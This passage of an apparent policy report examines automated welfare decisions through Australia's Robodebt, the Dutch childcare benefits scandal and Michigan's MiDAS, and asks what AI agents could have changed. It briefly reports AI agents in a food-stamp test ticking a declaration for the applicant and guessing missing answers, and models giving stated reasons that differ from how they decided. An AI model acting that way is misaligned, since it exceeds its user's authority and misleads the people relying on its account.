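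The objection about reasons is that a model can write a justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. Goldsmith and Yang note that the problem persists in recent models that appear to show their working. People also invent reasons after the fact, so models and caseworkers differ less in this respect than it first seems. This may not matter much in a single appeal, because a tribunal can test the stated reason against the law and the evidence, whatever produced the decision. It matters more for correcting the system. If a hidden instruction about previous missed appointments caused the cut, but the letter gives a lack of evidence as the reason, the man may win his appeal while the instruction continues to affect everyone else.

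Unaided human judgement is still not a safe standard. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss, Fording and colleagues gave American welfare case managers descriptions of invented clients who had broken programme rules, and varied the clients' apparent ethnicity. A discrediting detail in the description made case managers more likely to recommend cutting benefits for Black and Latina clients, but not for white clients. Administrative records consistently supported the finding for Black clients, but the results for Latina clients were mixed. An earlier missed appointment could be such a detail, so the man's chances with a caseworker might depend on his name.

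Taking away some of an official's discretion can help claimants, and technology as simple as the telephone can do it. Busch and Henriksen describe research by Wenger and Wilkins in which more women received benefits once people could claim by telephone instead of in person. The researchers attributed this to biased officials no longer being able to act on their prejudices.

Timing may also affect who gets an exception. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied how often front-line staff override policy recommendations and found that overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staff may be sensibly rationing a limited number of exceptions, and Monday cases may differ from the rest. But a person whose case comes up late on a Friday could also have a worse chance of an exception for no good reason.

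Bias in caseworkers' decisions is a stronger reason to supervise them than to replace them. A model trained on past decisions can learn the same bias, and would then apply it in every office at once. But its consistency makes the bias easier to detect, because an agency can submit the same letter under different names and compare the results. The agency can run that test thousands of times on an AI agent before using it, which would be impractical with its own staff. This helps little if the agency never runs the test or doesn't share the results.

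The objection about unusual people is a good reason to keep a person who can ask questions and depart from the usual answer. It is a much weaker defence of the typical overworked office, where the caseworker has no time to ring anyone. A fair test would compare agents with caseworkers as they actually work and judge both sets of decisions by an independent standard. *Street-Level AI* measured only the models' agreement with the points system and with caseworkers. Agreement cannot show which was right when a model and a caseworker disagreed.

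## Why did Robodebt run for years without being corrected?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax records to calculate and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used several versions of it to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for unlawfully calculated debts. Government lawyers raised the legal problem before the scheme began, and tribunal members later ruled against it in individual cases, but it continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reconstructed how this happened.

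### From annual pay to a fortnightly debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted each recipient. If that did not explain the difference, they required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. DHS might demand money back only after these checks.

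Robodebt removed most of this checking. Software compared the two sets of records, and DHS told the recipient to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient agreed with the employer's figure, could not explain the difference or did not reply, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights it covered. This method, called income averaging, became the default under Robodebt. Officials had previously used it only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real earnings.

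Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
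|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Reduction based on averaged income | No benefit claimed | A$450 |

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 for each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although she declared her income correctly and owes nothing. The 10% penalty that DHS could add would raise the debt to A$6,435.

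If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging is also accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits often don't. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and identified averaging as a key source of the mistaken debts. He had warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, and thought at the time that the government could not possibly have averaged incomes this way.

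The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later added more years. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. When the online system went into full operation in September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

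Robodebt did not involve AI. In Bushell-Embling's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (2023), the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel describes the scheme as ordinary human decisions applied at scale. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) adds that even software this simple can encode a prejudice, in this case the view that people on benefits are potential cheats. Anyone could have checked the arithmetic by hand, so the complexity of the technology cannot explain why the scheme lasted.

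### Proving that a debt does not exist

Robodebt required recipients to find evidence that they did not owe a debt, whereas DHS had previously needed evidence of a debt before claiming it. This change is often described as reversing the burden of proof. Recipients might need to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Those without payslips could ask former employers, but some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

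DHS also made it hard to ask for help. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

Many people never took part in the process. DHS wrote to the last postal address or online account it had for them, and people who had stopped claiming years before had often moved or no longer checked the account. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging. Other people logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it and might bill them. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had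 been through the online system, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### Advice before the launch and complaints after it

The Department of Social Services, a separate body, was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014 its in-house lawyers said that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

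By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had really changed. The proposal still involved 866,857 reviews, and the estimated gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Asking parliament to allow averaging would also have been awkward, because the law would have had to change people's entitlements for past years.

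Complaints came within months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, many of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December to explain how averaging produced false debts. Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers instead attacked the critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed.

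### An ombudsman who tested the software but not the law

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. Acting ombudsman Richard Glenn published his report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), in April. (Centrelink is the part of DHS that deals with benefits.) Glenn criticised the scheme's planning, testing and communication. He also recognised that it had shifted complicated fact-finding from the department to individuals, as The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported. But he found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017).

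In the Royal Commission's fuller account, Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate based on the available information. In the example above, that information is a single annual total, from which the software will correctly calculate A$5,850 every time. Glenn's report left out the separate question of whether the department could lawfully claim a debt on that information.

Part of the reason is what officials told Glenn. The policy department gave him a new legal opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or court decision. It held back the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Officials then said, falsely, that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data. The original plan had also allowed this. Missing documents are not the whole explanation, because by then Glenn had seen both opinions and could have reported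 that the government's lawyers had contradicted each other.

The ombudsman's eight recommendations aimed to make the online system easier to use, more transparent and fairer, and the department agreed to all of them. In a follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found significant progress, but DHS had persuaded the ombudsman's office to leave the question of legality out of that report. The two investigations therefore improved how people dealt with the calculation but left the unlawful calculation itself in place. Ministers and officials also cited the first report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the scheme was probably better protected than if nobody had investigated.

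### How DHS could lose appeals and carry on

Someone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of DHS. Few people were well placed to appeal, since the department's documents made it almost impossible to work out what had happened. But some of those who did appeal won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and other members reached the same conclusion. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, judges upheld the agency's harsh reading of the law for years.

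DHS obeyed each ruling, recalculating the debt from other evidence if told to, but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal. A claimant who had won had nothing to appeal against, so in practice only the government could have taken the question to the tribunal's second tier, and it had little reason to risk losing there. The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings in these cases, so later claimants could not look up Carney's reasoning and cite it.

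DHS could also point to rulings in its favour. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 114 other decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of each case. The Royal Commission found that these decisions, unlike Carney's, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. An official who only counted results might have thought the tribunal supported the scheme.

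Under the existing rules, a lost appeal could change the system. The law required the head of the policy department to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. DHS had also agreed to refer to that department any ruling that involved a significant legal error or policy issue, so that the department could consider whether to appeal. Holmes found that the averaging decisions met this test and that DHS should have referred them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

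One ruling did reach the policy department, in mid-2018. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney, who had by then left the tribunal. The department asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that officials could not determine someone's entitlement by averaging the income that employers had reported. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

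The courts eventually ended the scheme, but DHS avoided the first chance of a judgment. In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March the government's own lawyers told DHS that averaging could not establish a debt in her case. Instead of defending the method before a judge, the department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that Craig Storen, a former DHS manager, told the inquiry the department had still considered averaging valid. Holmes asked him why the department had not gone ahead in court if it was so confident.

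In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November, nearly five years after the first legal advice, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on such data alone. Shortly afterwards it finalised the settlement of a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that the averaged data in her case could not establish a debt.

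### Refunds, compensation and consequences

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who had never complained. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. Some of these people probably had been overpaid and owed some of that money, but the Royal Commission could not establish how many of the debts a proper check would have confirmed. Refunds also could not undo other harm. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and that some died by suicide.

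Compensation has taken longer. A class action began on the day the government announced its retreat and ended in a settlement in November 2020. That settlement covered only interest on money people had wrongly paid, and about half of them would have received less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The lawyers reopened it in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered how much the government had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

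The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Unlike the refunds, this money goes only to people who registered in time, so someone who has moved house or no longer opens government letters could miss out again.

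Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Morrison. NACC (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled policy department officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

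According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, neither Withnell nor Wilson will go before a criminal court on these findings because the commission did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. This is partly because prosecutors cannot use key admissions that people made during its investigation. Bovens's account of accountability begins with information, and both findings concern false information that the scheme's own officials gave, at two crucial moments, to people whose job was to examine it.

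### What could a citizen's agent have changed?

Nobody facing a Robodebt in 2016 had an AI agent, so we can only infer from how the scheme worked how one might have helped. It would probably have helped most with evidence. With access to the woman's email and bank records, an agent could have noticed the letter, found 13 wage payments followed by months without any, and set them out fortnight by fortnight. The amounts would not have matched exactly, because bank records show pay after tax and DHS used gross pay, but the dates would have shown that she was not working when she claimed. The agent could also have asked her former employer for payslips, which some people were too embarrassed to do themselves.

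An AI agent could not have read a paper letter sent to an address she had left. It might also have made things worse, because the first question on the website was whether the annual figure was right, and it was. In the food stamp test that Propel ran, agents ticked a declaration on the applicant's behalf and guessed at missing answers. An agent that did the same here could easily have confirmed the annual total and triggered the averaging that its user needed to avoid.

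A capable AI agent could have worked out how DHS had calculated the debt, even though the notice did not show the calculation, by dividing the annual income by 26, applying the benefit rules and finding that the result matched the demand. It could then have drafted an appeal that quoted the law on fortnightly income. That appeal might have changed the outcome in some of the 114 cases in which the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The agent would also have helped people who lacked the confidence to appeal, or who paid because proving their case was too stressful.

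An agent working for one person sees only that person's debt. A charity or company running agents for thousands of people, with their permission to compare cases, could have found the same calculation in all of them, perhaps during the 2015 pilots. Finding the pattern sooner would have spared some people but not necessarily ended the scheme. Newspapers had reported the pattern by January 2017, and averaging continued for almost three more years.

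Contesting debts in large numbers might have had more effect on the scheme's finances. Robodebt could save money only if most people didn't need an official's time. Even with limited resistance, DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries because the online system worked so badly. If most recipients had sent a well-documented objection, the cost of answering them might have persuaded ministers to correct the scheme when legal advice had not. But most recipients would have needed an AI agent to do this, and DHS might have responded by automating the rejections too.

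When DHS lost a case, no citizen's agent could have made it apply the result to anyone else. An agent that served its user well might have helped the department avoid a ruling. If DHS offers to reduce the woman's debt to zero, accepting is almost certainly best for her, and doing so ends the case. DHS tried this with Masterton. To get a judgment on the method, someone has to want more than their own money back and have lawyers willing to continue. An agent also could not have seen the 2014 legal advice or the Clayton Utz draft, which the government kept to itself.

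The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changes at several of these points. It said agencies should let independent experts examine the rules in their automated systems, and senior officials should hear about every significant tribunal decision. Department heads should have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor should publish first-tier rulings that matter for social security law or policy. In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all the recommendations for reform, at least in principle. With published rulings, a citizen's AI agent could find a decision like Carney's within seconds and cite it in the next appeal. For people who never appealed, the agency would still have to apply the ruling itself or be ordered to by someone with the power to do so.

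## Why did officials and courts not stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefit, often all of it. Some demands began with very small mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

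Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch scandal involved a self-learning algorithm, and it has become a standard warning about AI in welfare. But the algorithm only helped to choose which claims officials would check. Statutes, office policy and court rulings determined how large the debts were and how harshly they were collected.

### How €300 became €12,000

The Netherlands subsidises childcare through monthly advances to parents. The benefits office, then a branch of the tax authority, bases each advance on the parent's own estimate of her income and the hours of care she will use. After the year ends, the office works out the correct amount and claims back any excess. Advances help parents who could not afford to pay the nursery first and wait for a refund. But a wrong estimate or a lost receipt can leave parents owing money they have already spent on childcare. Between 2010 and 2015 the office sometimes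 demanded tens of thousands of euros from one family, according to *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020), a statement to parliament by a former head of the tax authority.

Parents have to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Suppose a nursery charges €12,300 for the year and a mother receives €12,000 in benefit, so she owes the remaining €300. She says she paid it in cash but has no receipt.

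The benefit was for childcare costs that the parent had actually paid, so the office reasoned that someone who could not prove the full cost was entitled to nothing. It therefore set the mother's benefit for the year at zero. The general statute on benefits said that a claimant owes the whole of any amount to be recovered, and the office took this to rule out a reduction. The mother therefore had to repay €12,000, forty times the sum she could not prove. The office's interpretation became known as the all-or-nothing reading.

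Under a proportional reading, she repays only €293. She can prove €12,000 of the €12,300, or 97.6%, so she keeps 97.6% of the benefit (€11,707).

It made sense to insist that parents pay their share, because paying gives them an interest in the price and some childminding agencies had attracted customers by promising that they would not have to pay. That justifies recovering something from a parent who did not pay, but it is a poor argument for recovering forty times as much, especially from a parent who did pay and lost the receipt. This result came from the statutes Parliament wrote and from how officials and judges chose to read them, not from an algorithm.

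### Stopping payments to a whole group

In 2013 the Dutch press reported that a gang had used Bulgarians to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded a harder line. The tax authority set up a team to find "facilitators", meaning childcare agencies and advisers it suspected of helping people cheat. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to the agency's customers before looking at any of their cases. In the best-known investigation, in 2014, it did this to a few hundred parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven.

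*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën, lists five signs the government now looks for that the office treated a parent with bias. The office may have stopped the benefit without assessing the individual, demanded too many documents, run a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for something it knew was missing, or refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. The case of the mother in the example could easily have shown most of these signs. Her payments stop because of the agency she uses, and a letter asks for a year of contracts and bank statements. She sends everything she has, but nobody mentions the missing €300 receipt until the office refuses her whole claim because of it.

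Officials chose these groups themselves. They also had a financial reason to be strict, because the money recovered was supposed to cover the cost of the extra fraud work.

### What the risk model added

From 2013 the office also scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check, who could not see why the score was high. One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If officials had previously checked foreign nationals more strictly, they would have found more mistakes among them, and a model trained on those results could treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

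In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, years after it should have deleted them. Officials had also used nationality when searching for organised fraud. In one case, they suspected some Ghanaian applicants and looked up every applicant of that nationality. Switching off the model would therefore have ended only part of the discrimination. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

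Individual complaints provide similar evidence. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen september-december 2025 (22e VGR)* (2026), an official progress report on compensation, counts 31 rulings by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on complaints from parents. The institute found indirect racial discrimination in 27 of them, direct discrimination in one and none in three. Parents who complain are not a typical sample, so these figures don't show how common discrimination was among all parents, but 28 findings are hard to attribute to a few careless officials.

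*Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a question-and-answer document from Amnesty, calls the scoring model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. This fits the evidence better than Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), which presents tens of thousands of false accusations as the result of the scoring system. Parents were already facing ruinous demands before 2013, and the Eindhoven parents came under suspicion through their childminding agency. Even without the model, the all-or-nothing reading would have cost the mother €12,000. Under a proportional rule, a missing €300 would have cost about €300, although officials using the model would still have checked foreign nationals unfairly.

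### A label in several systems

Someone who owes €12,000 and cannot pay it at once would normally ask for a payment plan that fits her income, since even spreading the debt over two years means paying €500 a month. The office refused such plans to parents it had labelled as causing the debt through intent or gross negligence. The label could also block an out-of-court settlement with all of a parent's creditors, according to *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) by the Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial division is the highest court for benefit cases.

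Gross negligence is a judgement about how a particular person behaved, and the office often made that judgement wrongly. It also used the label for other benefits. By the end of 2025, about 4,800 people had received money because the office had wrongly labelled them grossly negligent over rent, healthcare or child support benefits and so denied them a payment plan.

The label also shows how an error spreads. Bovens and Zouridis described a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. In *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, Peeters and Widlak (2023) use the scandal to add a further stage, in which a decision depends on data and labels that pass between many linked systems, and each step takes the previous result as given. A fraud investigation leads to a zero entitlement, which creates a debt, and the debt and the label then determine what collection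 staff will offer. Staff at each step can follow their own instructions correctly and still ruin an innocent family. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe call this kind of exclusion by information systems "digital cages" in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*.

An ordinary mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose the population register still lists the mother's former partner at her address. The benefits office counts his income as hers and lowers her childcare, rent and healthcare benefits. That creates three debts, which the office can deduct from any benefit she still receives. Even if she gets the register corrected, someone still has to find and reverse each decision that followed from the error.

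Until 2020, the tax authority kept a separate blacklist of some 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Many entries were wrong or out of date. People generally did not know they were on the list, so they could hardly ask for a correction.

### The warnings of 2017

Lower-level officials noticed problems with the fraud investigations long before ministers acted. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman also called the treatment of these families disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. Unlike his Australian counterpart on Robodebt, he answered the central question, but his findings made little difference for about two more years.

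Both warnings dealt with only one investigation of a few hundred parents, so the office could treat it as an isolated case even though the all-or-nothing reading applied to everyone. Admitting fault would also have raised the question of how many other parents the office had treated the same way.

Parents could not easily prove the pattern. The office often did not tell them which document was missing or why it suspected them, so they sent the same papers again and were refused again. Its files were incomplete, and it did not always give the courts everything it had. When some of the Eindhoven parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

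Some of these problems continue. In November 2026 the Council of State ruled on the case of a woman who believed the office had labelled her as grossly negligent. The office told her it had searched its systems and found no sign of the label, but gave her no way to check. Because the label can be stored in several systems, the court had staff demonstrate at the hearing how they search for it. It then ruled that the office cannot simply say it found no label. Depending on the case, the office must hand over the relevant parts of the file or show which systems it searched and how. This is a sensible standard for a decision record, but it comes more than a decade after many of these debts.

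### A court that kept to the strict reading

Many parents who lost at internal review appealed to a district court and then to the Council of State. For years the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and lower courts generally followed it. Each ruling gave the benefits office a better reason to reject the next objection, and ministers could say that the office was only applying the law.

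The judges had real arguments, since the statute said that the claimant owes the whole amount. The Dutch constitution does not let courts strike down an act of parliament as unconstitutional, and treating everyone with a missing receipt alike is fair in one sense. Parliament had also wanted a tough approach. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the lower house had passed the cabinet's poor laws and then failed to correct them, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Judges also saw the parents' cases one at a time, often relying on the office's incomplete files, so each case could look like a harsh but isolated result.

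On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that a parent who could prove part of the costs was entitled to a proportional benefit, and that the office could weigh the consequences before demanding everything back. Parliament had not rewritten the provisions in the meantime, so this milder reading had been available all along. That greatly weakens the claim that the law left judges no choice, although the milder reading was probably easier to see in 2019, after a year of press coverage, than when the first cases arrived.

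The first parliamentary inquiry, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the benefits office. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), the government summarized the inquiry as finding that many parents had never stood a chance. In November 2021, the Council of State's judicial division published a study of its own role and acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long. Shortly before, the head of the data protection authority had accused the court of discrimination, as Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported.

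Such self-examination is rare and useful, but it came two years after the court had changed course, and the judges had an obvious interest in how people would remember the episode. The outside inquiry of 2020 is therefore better evidence that the courts failed.

### Who counts as a victim?

In 2020 the government expected to compensate several thousand parents. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, with an average award of about €40,400. The organisation repays the sum the parent lost, adds 25% of that sum and €500 for every six months the problem lasted, and awards at least €30,000. If the mother in the example had her first bad letter in January 2015 and her decision in January 2025, she would get back her €12,000, plus €3,000 for the 25% and €10,000 for the ten years. That adds up to €25,000, so she would receive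 the minimum instead. About 60% of victims received the minimum, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate, Eerste Kamer (2026).

The organisation also made mistakes. It first did a quick check of each application, then a full review in which parents could tell their story. About 14,740 victims, a third of the total, failed the quick check and were recognised only at the full review. The published figures imply that roughly four in ten people who continued after failing the quick check were found to be victims. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing it. Their cases may well have been weaker on average, but it would be surprising if none of them was a victim.

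Whether all the compensated parents were victims is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them were not. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from seven insiders and internal documents. The recovery organisation had recognised many parents as victims on the grounds that the office stopped their benefit without first writing to them. A database of letters sent and received suggested that the office often had written. Those in charge barred staff from using the database because they assumed it was incomplete, but government auditors concluded in early 2026 that it was reliable.

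The state secretary for the recovery operation rejected the report in July. She argued that the database can show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied, and that bias could have taken other forms. She is right on both points, so the figure of 20,000 has not been established. The true figure will remain unknown, because she has also ruled out reassessing the files, on the grounds that parents were promised certainty and a new investigation would frighten many of them. The organisation now uses the database when a parent objects or goes to court, so parents who challenge a decision face evidence that it ignored for everyone else.

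That state secretary is Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo. She is in charge of an operation with a budget of €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, and by October 2026 it was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Basic compensation accounted for just over €1.7 billion of this by the end of 2025. Much of the rest is for further damage, debts, help for families and running the operation, which had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff.

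Basic awards are almost finished, but claims for further damage, such as lost income or illness, are not. More than 20,000 parents had filed such a claim by June 2026. The foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September and needs to complete at least 675 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Palmen's target is the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she is expected to miss it and that each extra year would cost about €200 million.

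Courts have had little success in speeding up the office's overdue decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State (Raad van State) concluded that fining the office for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. On 2 December, it said in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual damage. It will therefore keep giving the office the standard two weeks, though parents have little reason to expect the office to meet that deadline.

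### When the appeal repeats the error

In Australia's Robodebt cases, tribunal members such as Terry Carney identified the error, and the department kept their rulings from affecting anyone else. In the Netherlands, an independent court ruled on the central question and the benefits office followed its rulings, but those rulings were wrong until October 2019. Because they were published and applied to everyone, which would have helped in Australia, the error spread further.

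A citizen's AI agent would have had the same difficulty. In 2016 a careful agent could have organised the mother's bank statements, found the leading cases and correctly predicted that she would lose, and it might have advised her not to appeal. To win, she would have needed to argue that the settled case law was wrong, and probably to show that thousands of other parents were losing everything over similar sums. The judges who heard her appeal were independent, but they read the law the same way as the officials she was appealing against.

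## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated decisions?

Few automated decisions reach a judge. More often, an agency employee checks the software's output. Michigan's unemployment insurance system provides an unusually large test of this kind of check, because the state later reviewed more than 60,000 fraud accusations. Software alone had made some of them, and an investigator had also handled the others.

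### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", because staff were reluctant to find fraud and thought the result too punitive. The designers were therefore trying to remove the hesitation a human reviewer might have brought to a case.

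MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual income over fortnights. Anyone who had claimed benefit in one of those weeks then appeared to have hidden earnings. One claimant's notice listed earnings of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency demanded $4,706 ($362 for each of the 13 weeks) plus a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement with the agency, so the accusation was not proven false, but the identical weekly figures suggest that the software had averaged her wages.

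Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by intentionally misrepresenting or hiding something important. To establish intent, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had deliberately given false information and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", the software found intentional fraud, even if she had denied giving false information. It made the same finding if she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Federal officials examined a set of these cases and found that most of the fraud findings were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

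Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS could review claims going back six years, so some of them had long since stopped claiming. Online users received an email that asked them to check their account but didn't mention fraud. The agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier mail had been returned. It then announced its finding in two notices that had the same title and form number and didn't mention each other. The notice alleging fraud did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages. Some people say they first heard of the accusation when the agency took their money.

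### What the investigators added

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and that 93% were wrong. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the final review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Software alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the reviewers reversed 85% of those. The software had opened the other 22,589 cases and referred them to an investigator, and the reviewers reversed 44% of those.

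These reversals concern the accusation of fraud. In most of them, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The distinction matters a great deal because the penalty for fraud is four times the debt.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and may have sent them the ones with better evidence, so we can't conclude that investigators caught about half of the software's mistakes. Even if they did, more than two in five of the accusations they handled were overturned on review.

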